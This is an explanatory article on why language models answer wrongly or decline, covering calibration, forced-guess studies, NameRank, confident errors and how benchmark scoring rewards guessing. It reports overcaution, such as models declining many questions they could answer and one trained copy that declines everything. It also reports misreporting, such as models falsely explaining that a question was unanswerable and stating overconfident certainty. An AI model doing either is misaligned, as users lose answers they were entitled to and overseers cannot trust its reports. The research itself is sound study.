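Three properties of a model determine how often it answers wrongly and how often it declines. Its knowledge limits how many right answers it could give if it always answered. Its confidence may be a good or poor guide to whether its answer is right. Its answering threshold is the confidence below which it declines. Two rates can't determine three properties, so models can have the same rates for different reasons.

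### One model, three thresholds

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions. It is 90% confident in its best answer to 40 of them, 50% confident for 30 and 10% confident for the other 30. Because its confidence matches its accuracy, its best answers are right for 36, 15 and 3 questions, respectively.

| Answering threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
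| None (answers everything) | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46% |
| 30% | 51 | 19 | 30 | 27% |
| 70% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 10% |

The model has the same knowledge and the same calibration in every row, so the threshold alone accounts for the differences.

A badly calibrated model could also produce the last row. Suppose a model is 99% confident on questions it gets right 90% of the time, 80% confident on those it gets right 50% of the time, and 60% confident on those it gets right 10% of the time. With a threshold of 95%, it answers the same 40 questions and gets 4 wrong. Its hallucination rate is low because the high threshold happens to offset its overconfidence.

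Good calibration doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate either. A model with 54% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated on these questions, since 54% of its answers are right. But its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers, so any confidence threshold would make it answer every question or none. It would lack what researchers call discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

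Nor does declining prove ignorance. With a 70% threshold, the model declines 60 questions and would have answered 18 of them correctly.

### Experiments that change how often models decline

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied confidence and the threshold separately. They tested models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, giving four possible answers for each. When GPT-4o had to choose an answer, it was correct 63.7% of the time. They then added an option to decline and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined the other 56.6%.

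GPT-4o's confidence was estimated from the probabilities it gave the four options, adjusted to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. At about 77% confidence, it was as likely to answer as to decline. The shift from declining to answering as confidence rose was gradual, so it sometimes answered well below that level and sometimes declined well above it.

Researchers also changed the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B directly by altering its internal activity. The declination rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, while accuracy among the answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the model kept the answers it gave under the low-confidence push, about half of the additional ones were right. Gemma had been declining many questions that it could answer almost as accurately as the ones it attempted.

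Telling a model what confidence threshold to use affects how often it declines, but models don't apply the number literally. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. It declined more often as the threshold rose. But on questions where its measured confidence was 80%, it declined about half the time when the threshold was only 46%. With the same wording, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had to rephrase the instruction.

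Models don't follow points and penalties literally either. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini in *I-CALM* on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions built from Wikidata, many about obscure subjects. They told the model that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and declining earned 0.4, and 41.8% of its answers were wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points should make a model that maximises its score answer only when it is more than 99% confident, but 42.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points cut the share to 28.5%, although a model that maximised its score would then have declined every question.

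### Making models answer what they declined

Making a model guess is the most direct way to find out whether it could have correctly answered a question it declined. Epoch AI's instruction tells the model to guess throughout a test, but a comparison also requires a record of which questions the model would have declined without that instruction.

Zong and colleagues kept such a record by asking for a best guess after every "I don't know". With a simple instruction to decline when uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the PopQA questions and got 78% of those right. Their figures imply that it guessed correctly on about 36% of the questions it declined, so it had declined more than half of the questions it could answer correctly.

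Given the same instruction, Llama 3 8B declined almost every question, answering only 0.2% of them, although it had answered about 31% correctly without the instruction. It gave wrong answers to roughly 0.02% of all questions, but this very low hallucination rate is not evidence of good calibration.

Other forced-guess results vary widely. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained a Qwen model to reply "unknown" when the documents it had retrieved did not contain the answer. When forced to answer, the model was right on only 11% of the questions it had declined. The table compares this result with those for closed-book questions. The SimpleQA figures are estimates from separate runs and assume that the model's other answers stayed the same.

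| Model and test | Right when it chose to answer | Right when forced to answer declined questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA (Kalai and colleagues) | 43% | about 9% |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA (Zong and colleagues) | 78% | about 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, PopQA (Zong and colleagues) | 68% | about 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, with documents (*Cross-Agent Learning Signals*) | 54% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA with four options (Kumaran and colleagues) | 69% | about 60% |

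A large gap between the two columns means the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. GPT-4o's gap is small, so its declinations are weak evidence of what it knew. Random guessing would score 25% on that test, and some of the wrong options were easy to rule out, such as "Golden Gate" for the winner of the Frank Rosenblatt Award.

Luck may also explain some correct forced guesses, especially when the question asks for something like a country, but it doesn't explain all of them. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models declined some questions when "Unknown" was available. When the researchers removed that option, the models got about 66% of those questions right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yet when asked why they had declined, the models answered at least 94.6% of the time that the question could not be answered.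 A model's explanation for declining is therefore poor evidence of whether it could have answered correctly.

### Error at each level of coverage

A forced-guess run compares two ways of answering, while a risk-coverage curve covers the range from answering almost nothing to answering everything. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions answered and risk as the per-attempt hallucination rate.

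To draw the curve, a researcher collects an answer and a confidence score for every question, ranks the answers by confidence and calculates the risk for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of trading errors against rejected cases to work by Chow in 1970.

In the 100-question example, risk is 10% at 40% coverage, 27% at 70% and 46% at full coverage. Choosing a threshold only picks a point on this risk-coverage curve. If the model instead declined at random, its expected risk would be 46% at every coverage level.

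Zong and colleagues tried different prompts on GPT-5 mini and plotted the error rate among answers against the share of questions the model declined. The results for all the prompts lay near a single curve. Prompts that produced fewer wrong answers did so largely by making the model answer less often.

The method of choosing which questions to answer can still affect the error rate. At 44.7% coverage, 60.5% of Llama 3 8B's answers were wrong when the researchers selected them by the probabilities of the words in the answer, and 57.1% were wrong when they used the model's stated confidence. When the model itself decided which questions to answer, under a prompt that combined points, stated confidence and principles such as truthfulness, 51.5% were wrong.

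A lower curve doesn't always mean better judgement, because a model that knows more makes fewer errors at full coverage. Zong and colleagues therefore also take the share of would-be wrong answers that the model declined and subtract the share of would-be right answers that it declined. A model that declines at random scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1. With a 70% threshold, the model in the example declines 42 of its 46 would-be wrong answers and 18 of its 54 would-be right answers, so it scores 0.58. With the simple instruction to decline when uncertain, GPT-5 mini scored 0.345 on PopQA and Llama 3 8B scored 0.006.

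### Comparing confidence with accuracy

None of these measures tests calibration directly. Wei and colleagues did so in two ways with OpenAI's models when they introduced SimpleQA in 2024.

One test asked each model for its best guess and its confidence in that guess as a percentage. When the answers were grouped by stated confidence, accuracy rose with confidence but stayed well below it, so the models were overconfident. The larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

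In the other test, they asked each question 100 times, with a setting that lets the answers vary, and measured how often the most common answer appeared. If a model replies "Michio Sugeno" 80 times out of 100, its confidence by this measure is 80%. More frequent answers were more often right for every model, and for o1-preview the frequency roughly equaled the accuracy. How often a model repeats an answer can therefore be a better measure of its confidence than the percentage it reports.

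They grouped answers by matching text, which would count "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" as different answers and make the model look less sure. Later methods, including one in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), group answers by meaning. That paper also cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning during post-training often worsens calibration.

Later tests of stated confidence still find overconfidence. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) repeated the first SimpleQA test with questions about software development. Accuracy again rose with stated confidence, and every model was overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

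On PopQA, which is closer to a test of names, Zong and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Under their combined prompt, the gap was 10 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 33 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 45 for Llama 3 8B. Yet Llama scored highest of the three, at 0.49, on the measure of declining the right questions. Its stated confidence was far too high, but its decisions about when to answer still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so poor calibration in the strict sense doesn't always lead to poor decisions about declining.

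### NameRank: measuring recognition alone

A test can also measure only what models recognise, without distinguishing between the two failures. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduced one such test, NameRank, in July. It covers 4,685 people, software tools, papers and other things. Li and Shi gave 36 models each name with a short description, such as a person's job and field, and asked what they knew about it. They told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name.

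A Gemini model graded the responses against a reference text. A response earned credit only if it contained a specific fact that was true of that exact person or thing and that nobody could guess or work out from the description. The score for a name is

NameRank = (number of models that earn credit) / 36

so a score of 0.12 means that about four models recognised the name. Declining scores zero, and so does an invented biography, however fluent. Fictional people and things scored 0.02 or less, apart from fictional papers, which scored 0.06 because a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper is about.

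| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Authors listed on GPT-5's system card | 0.09 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Turing Award winners | 0.97 |

Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people mainly through named work. Jiayi Weng scored 0.22, while Tianshou, a software library Weng created, scored 0.78. Citation counts explained only about a fifth of the variation in researchers' scores. A benchmark maker who picks people by medals or citations could therefore misjudge how hard the questions are.

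Differences between names explained 56% of the variation in grades, while differences between models explained 9%. Li and Shi describe one group of models that often refuses to answer when it doesn't recognise a name, and another that always writes a confident biography instead. Two models from different groups could therefore recognise the same names and contribute equally to NameRank but give very different numbers of false answers.

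Across the whole test, 84,518 responses earned credit and 43,831 gave an answer without earning credit. If those counts cover all 4,685 names and 36 models, about 40,000 responses were refusals, so the failures split almost evenly between uncredited answers and refusals. The uncredited answers were not necessarily all false, since some may only have repeated the description or made general statements.

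In a separate set of 258 news events, both failures were rarer for better-known subjects. For the tenth of events with the fewest Wikipedia page views, models earned credit 61% of the time, refused 12% of the time, and gave answers that earned no credit the remaining 27% of the time. For the most viewed tenth, the figures were 95%, 1% and about 4%.

NameRank reflects a model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge, because a cautious model may reply "unknown" about someone it partly recognises. Li and Shi found that models with more recent training data recognised more names, including names that had been well known for years. They attribute this to both greater ability and greater willingness to commit to an answer. The scores also depend on the grader. On a sample of responses, GPT-5.1 gave credit to 42% and Gemini to 57%, though both ranked the groups of names in the same order.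 Comparisons between names are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

### Asking models which names they know

Asking a model how much it knows would be easier than testing it. Li and Shi tried this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 400 real names and 30 fictional ones. They showed each model 3,350 pairs of names and asked which name in each pair it knew more specific facts about. The model could also answer that it knew both equally well or recognised neither.

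Li and Shi used these choices to rank the names for each model. The rankings correlated closely with one another (about 0.90) and fairly well with how many of the 36 models recognised each name (0.53 to 0.61). But among the names a model knew, its ranking had almost no correlation with how well it had described them in the main test. Li and Shi conclude that the choices reflected how famous a name is rather than what the model knew about it.

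That conclusion is probably too strong. The measure of how well a model described someone came from a single response and depended on which facts the reference text included, so a weak correlation is not surprising. The models did better when they only had to tell a name they knew from one they didn't. They chose the known name in 63% to 74% of pairs and the unknown one in 9% to 14%, and mostly declined to choose in the rest. They chose a fictional name over a known one only once in 684 comparisons. Self-reports seem useful for finding names a model doesn't know at all, but not for estimating how many facts it knows about a familiar person.

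### Confident errors and the limits of a threshold

A confidence threshold can remove only low-confidence wrong answers. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the high-confidence ones. They define a delusion as a wrong answer that the model gives with more confidence than its average for right answers on the same test.

A few confident errors don't show that a model is badly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model makes some. In the 100-question example, the model's average confidence in its right answers is about 74%. It gives 4 wrong answers with 90% confidence, which is above that average, so they count as delusions. They make up about 9% of its 46 errors.

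The models that Xu and colleagues tested had many more. Llama 3.1 8B answered 28.8% of TriviaQA questions wrongly. The share of those errors that counted as delusions depended on how the researchers measured confidence. It was 20% when they used the consistency of repeated answers, 26% with the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and 62% or 69% with the confidence it stated, depending on the prompt. For Mistral 7B, 92% of errors were delusions by stated confidence, so the confidence it stated was almost useless for finding errors.

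Models rarely declined these questions. Xu and colleagues tried prompts that emphasized honesty to different degrees, and Llama 3.1 8B declined delusions less often than other errors under all of them. The difference remained after they trained it to answer "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. Models also kept delusions more often than other errors when asked to reconsider. Some difference is expected because a model that declines when its confidence is low will still give its most confident errors.

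Delusions by definition have higher confidence than the average right answer, so a confidence threshold high enough to exclude all of them would also exclude every right answer with below-average confidence, and probably many others.

A better measure of confidence would reduce this drawback, but combining existing measures gave mixed results. Combining three measures reduced delusions to 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors. For Qwen2.5 72B, the same combination gave 34%, worse than the 23% from word probabilities alone.

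Checking answers with other models removed more of them. Xu and colleagues checked each answer from Llama 3.1 8B with three other models and kept it only if enough of them supported it. Questions without a kept answer count as declined in the table.

| Support required | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Delusions (included in wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 28.8% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| One model | 58.8% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 4.3% |
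| Two models | 47.2% | 6.3% | 46.5% | 2.8% |
| All three models | 31.1% | 2.7% | 66.2% | 1.2% |

Requiring support from one model removed 16.8 points of wrong answers and 10.5 points of right ones, a trade-off many users would accept. Requiring support from three models instead of two removed another 3.6 points of wrong answers but 16.1 points of right ones. Some delusions remained even with three, presumably because all four models had learned the same mistake.

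Confident errors are still common in newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six leading laboratories, including Claude Fable 5, answered questions whose evidence was buried among other material. They gave 167 wrong answers and stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of them. Declining whenever stated confidence was 80% or lower would therefore have prevented at most 47 of the errors. The task supplied the evidence, so the proportion of confident errors may differ when models recall names from memory.

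## Single scores and the behaviour they reward

The worse a wrong answer is compared with no answer, the more confident a model should be before it answers, perhaps 70% rather than 30%. Anyone who ranks models by a single score assumes how much worse a wrong answer is, often without stating it. Readers can work out this assumption from the score's break-even chance, which is how likely a guess must be to be right before it can be expected to raise the score. The break-even chance is zero for accuracy and much higher for some other scores.

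### Accuracy never punishes a guess

Accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a declination, so a guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice on any test graded only as right or wrong, because whatever a model believes about the question, some answer has at least a small chance of being right.

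They also examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, language models rate replies to real users' chats on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user may get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors may get a 5 or 6, so an invented name could score higher than "I don't know".

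Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so the scores affect how models behave. OpenAI argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty is not enough, and that the main scoreboards have to stop rewarding lucky guesses.

### The F-score and its low break-even chance

Wei and colleagues proposed the F-score as a single number for SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy, C/N, and the share of attempts that are correct, C/(C + W), which simplifies to

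F = 2C/(N + C + W)

A model that answers every question has an F-score equal to its accuracy, so it needs to get about 30% of all questions right to score about 30%. A model that declines some questions and gets 80% of its attempts right can reach about the same score with only 19% of all questions right, so the F-score gives some credit for declining.

But the credit is small. Suppose a model answers one question that it would otherwise have declined, with a chance p of being right. On average, the numerator rises by 2p. The denominator rises by exactly 1, because there is one more attempt. Adding 2p to the top and 1 to the bottom raises the fraction if 2p is greater than F, so a guess pays whenever

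p > F/2

F can't exceed 100%, so the break-even chance is never above 50%. Wei and colleagues warn that a guess with better than even odds always raises the F-score, and credit Kalai with pointing this out. The problem is worse than that warning suggests for weak models, because their F-scores are lower and can be raised by less likely guesses. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% on SimpleQA in 2024, so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have raised it. For Claude 3 Haiku, at 8.2%, the figure was 4%.

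GPT-5 mini's F-score barely differs between its two SimpleQA runs. It works out to 23.4% when the model could decline and 22.0% when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, even though guessing more than tripled its wrong answers.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A test maker can set the price directly by subtracting L points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, and declining still earns zero. The guess pays if

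p > L/(1 + L)

The net score uses a penalty of 1, so its break-even chance is 50%. A penalty of 3 raises it to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. Wei and colleagues noted that at a penalty of 9, a model needs to get at least 90% of its attempts right to avoid a negative score, and none of the models they tested in 2024 came close to 90%.

The best answering policy depends on the penalty. The table shows scores for the perfectly calibrated model from the earlier 100-question example, which has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 40 questions, 50% on 30 and 10% on the other 30.

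| Answering threshold | Accuracy (penalty 0) | F-score | Net score (penalty 1) | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answers everything) | 54 | 54 | 8 | −84 |
| 30% | 51 | 60 | 32 | −6 |
| 70% | 36 | 51 | 32 | 24 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering every question gives the highest accuracy, the 30% threshold gives the highest F-score, and the 70% threshold gives the highest score at a penalty of 3. The two thresholds tie on net score because they differ only on the 30 questions with even odds, where guessing doesn't change the score on average. At a penalty of 3, the 30% threshold scores lower than declining every question. A developer could move the model up or down a leaderboard just by changing how readily it answers.

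Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of L for wrong answers is equivalent to scoring them zero and giving a reward of L/(1 + L) for declining. A penalty of 3 becomes a reward of 0.75. On that scale, the four policies in the table score 54, 73.5, 81 and 75, the same order as in the last column. Kalai and colleagues chose rewards for their own experiment because the incentive is easier to explain. If declining earns 75% credit, it makes sense to answer only when more than 75% sure.

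### The Omniscience Index and the model that always declines

Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of 1 for the main score on AA-Omniscience. They called it the Omniscience Index:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Here p is the number of partially correct answers, which neither add nor subtract points. The index runs from −100 to 100, and Artificial Analysis now calls it the Net Score.

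A model that declined every question would score zero. When the test came out in November 2025, that score would have ranked fourth, because only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. The model would have outranked GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which had one of the two highest accuracies, at 39%.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that no model behaved that way, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the break-even chance from 50% to 33%. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of zero.

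The smaller penalty would also have reversed the order of two real models. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and had an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and about 22% wrongly, for an index of about −6. With a half-point penalty, GPT-5 would have scored about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5. Neither order is obviously correct, because GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku but also more than twice as many wrong ones.

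A model that always declines scores zero, and its strange rank mattered more when most models scored below that. The leader on the current version scores 67, so declining everything no longer looks like a way to rank first. The choice of penalty is still a judgement. Wei and colleagues call any fixed value "somewhat arbitrary", and Kalai and colleagues say that a 50% break-even chance does not suit every use, although they think it is arguably better than the 0% under accuracy scoring.

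### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how it will be scored and repeating the test with several penalties for wrong answers. They call this an "open rubric". No single penalty has to suit every use, because the test measures whether a model can adjust to whatever penalty it is given. The test also separates two abilities that ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish, since a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline when they do.

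The idea was tested on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to find out whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing false answers. The model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it declines.

Each cell in the table gives the score without this consistency check, followed by the score with it.

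| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

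With no rule in the prompt, the check reduced the share of questions answered wrongly (accuracy minus net score) from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. But accuracy also fell, by 3 to 13 points, so a company that wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would have left the check out.

Once the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every score in the table, and it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of zero, the model should never decline under the rule, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The small gains in accuracy therefore come from choosing between two answers, not from declining.

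Under a penalty, the check raised net scores even when models were not told the scoring rule. Stating the rule removed the conflict with accuracy. It also helped models that had no check. Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told about the penalty, about as much as it gained from the check alone. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty, so its ordinary accuracy had understated how many questions it could answer.

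All four models were still overconfident. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so declining every question would have scored higher. The experiment used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so it is a poor guide to which model is best. The check takes a lot of compute because it needs two answers and a comparison for each question.

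Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without a stated scoring rule is closer to ordinary use. Such a test could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, which a test with a stated rule cannot. But test makers would have to put a number on the harm from each kind of error, which is difficult. When there is no agreed number, stating the rule at least keeps a model from losing marks for misjudging what the test maker wanted.

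Another limitation is that the score has only three categories, so a hedged guess still counts as a full attempt. Kalai and colleagues say they kept the categories simple on purpose and would like tests that also handle degrees of hedging.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

An open rubric is useful only if models act on the number in it. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using the same wording on smaller open models. The main set was 12 saved versions of models from four families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of post-training. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA.

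Moon varied the stated threshold and whether the prompt included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average declination rate.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly changed how often models declined, while the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, models declined slightly less often as the rule became stricter, when they should have declined more often. Some also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. This happened on between 1.4% and 40.1% of the questions, depending on the model. The 91% would have been nearly as high under a lenient rule, so a test maker who looked only at that figure might have wrongly concluded that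 the models were following a strict one.

Moon got better control by moving the threshold out of the prompt. A program asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected that figure using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if the corrected figure was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose. The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. When Moon based the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a 75% threshold, the result was worse than declining every question.

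Larger models may do better, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more at higher penalties. But Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 frontier models hardly responded to announced penalties of 1 to 100 points on school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also reports that models kept answering hard questions as the penalty rose, and their average scores fell well below zero. The models' stated confidence barely changed, so the problem seems to lie in how they use it.

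The difference in subject may explain part of the disagreement. A model can work through a mathematics problem and reach an answer it has some reason to believe, but it either remembers who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award or doesn't. This is only a guess until someone tests the same models with the same wording on both kinds of question.

### Using the penalty in training

A penalty has a stronger effect when developers build it into training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each copy earned 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for "I don't know", and lost points for a wrong solution. The penalty was fixed for each copy but differed between copies.

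The copy trained with no penalty almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and those copies declined 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles but only 5% to 15% of the easy ones. A penalty of 20 was so harsh that the copy trained with it learned to decline everything.

No copy was best under every scoring rule. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the copy trained without a penalty scored highest, at 0.837 points per puzzle. When each wrong answer carried a 20-point penalty, that copy scored −2.36, while the copy trained with a 10-point penalty scored 0.559.

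The effect was milder on competition mathematics, where Mohamadi and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell by only about one percentage point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined about a third of the problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for declining gives similar control, and that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers with little loss of performance.

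None of these tasks involved recalling names, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over. The results still support the claim that models learn to decline about as often as their rewards make worthwhile. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model to adjust to any penalty stated in the prompt. It declined only slightly more often as the penalty rose, and it did not match the copies each trained for a single penalty.

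### Publishing the numbers separately

A test maker can report accuracy and a hallucination rate side by side instead of choosing a penalty. Artificial Analysis does this for AA-Omniscience, but it also has to decide how much each should count in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. VentureBeat reports that version 4 of the index gave each a weight of 6.25%. Version 5.0 uses the weights described earlier, 10% for accuracy and 5% for hallucination.

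This puts a direct measure of false answers on a widely used leaderboard, as OpenAI had urged. But the same index still partly rewards guessing. It gives 10% of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions on which only correct answers count, so a wrong guess scores the same as declining.

Weights also imply a price for a wrong answer. If A is a model's accuracy and H its per-failure hallucination rate, answering one more question on AA-Omniscience raises its index score on average only if

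p > 1/(3 − 2A − H)

Here p is again the chance of being right. With accuracy and hallucination rate both at 50%, the break-even value of p is 67%. Under the equal weights of version 4, it would have been 100%, so the new weights make answering more attractive.

For the best models, learning a fact can raise the per-failure hallucination rate enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 fails roughly 630 questions and answers about 360 of those wrongly. If it correctly answers one question that it used to decline, it gains 0.0033 index points for accuracy but loses 0.0045 for its hallucination rate, so its overall score falls. The effect is tiny for one question, but Artificial Analysis is unlikely to have intended an incentive to withhold correct answers. A penalty per wrong answer avoids this problem because a correct answer always adds a point.

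Different scores can also rank two models in opposite orders, as they do for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 on the original AA-Omniscience.

| Score | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 43% |
| F-score | 55% | 49% |
| Net score | 13 | 10 |
| Penalty of 3 | about −68 | about −56 |
| Points at version 4 weights (maximum 12.5) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Points at version 5.0 weights (maximum 15) | 6.0 | 6.4 |

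Gemini leads on the first three scores and Claude on the rest. An overall index alone doesn't show why. Machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka's gallery of models lists the index's four category scores next to the total, but even the "General" category combines both AA-Omniscience numbers with HLE-Diamond.

Readers who have the two numbers separately can choose their own penalty for wrong answers. Per hundred questions, Gemini gave 11 more correct answers than Claude and about 8 more wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and Claude is better if it does more.

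## Results across models, 2024 to 2026

PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of publicly available facts about people, comes closer than most tests to being only about names. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, April 2025) reports tests of two models that reason in writing before they answer, and compares them with an older model, o1.

### Filling in PersonQA's missing declination rate

OpenAI gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model but no declination rate. Subtracting the two published rates from 100% gives the declination rate only if both are shares of all questions.

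On PersonQA, accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 63% for o1, 92% for o3 and 84% for o4-mini. They would add up to 100% if both counted only attempted answers, so at least one must be a share of all questions, although OpenAI describes the test as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". The table assumes that accuracy is a share of all questions, as it is on most tests, and shows what follows if the hallucination rate is per question or per attempt.

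| Model | Correct | Published hallucination rate | If per question | If per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 16% wrong, 37% declined | 9% wrong, 44% declined |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 33% wrong, 8% declined | 29% wrong, 12% declined |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 48% wrong, 16% declined | 33% wrong, 31% declined |

OpenAI's later model card for gpt-oss provides some evidence for the last column. It lists almost the same PersonQA accuracy for o4-mini, 35.6%, but a hallucination rate of 36.1% instead of 48%. If OpenAI had switched from a per-attempt rate to a per-question rate, o4-mini would have answered about 33% of all questions wrongly in the first document and 36% in the second, a plausible difference between two runs. The alternative is that o4-mini or the grading changed a lot while accuracy barely changed. This evidence covers only one model, so the declination rates are best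 treated as ranges.

The order of the models is the same either way. On questions about people, o1 declined most often and o3 least.

### More claims, both true and false

OpenAI says o3 has a higher hallucination rate because it "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes both more accurate claims and more false ones. The figures support this, since o3 gave 12 more correct answers per hundred questions than o1 and 17 to 20 more wrong ones.

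Only about 40% of o3's additional answers were correct, compared with at least 75% of o1's answers. So o3 seems to have answered many questions on which o1 would have had low confidence. It may also have learned more facts about people, but we can't tell from these figures, because o1 might have got some of the same answers right if it had guessed. OpenAI says that more research is needed to understand the results.

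OpenAI explains o4-mini's results by saying that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. Less knowledge explains the lower accuracy but doesn't by itself explain the wrong answers, because a model that knows less can also decline more, as Claude 3 Haiku did on SimpleQA. Although o4-mini knew fewer answers than o1, it declined fewer questions.

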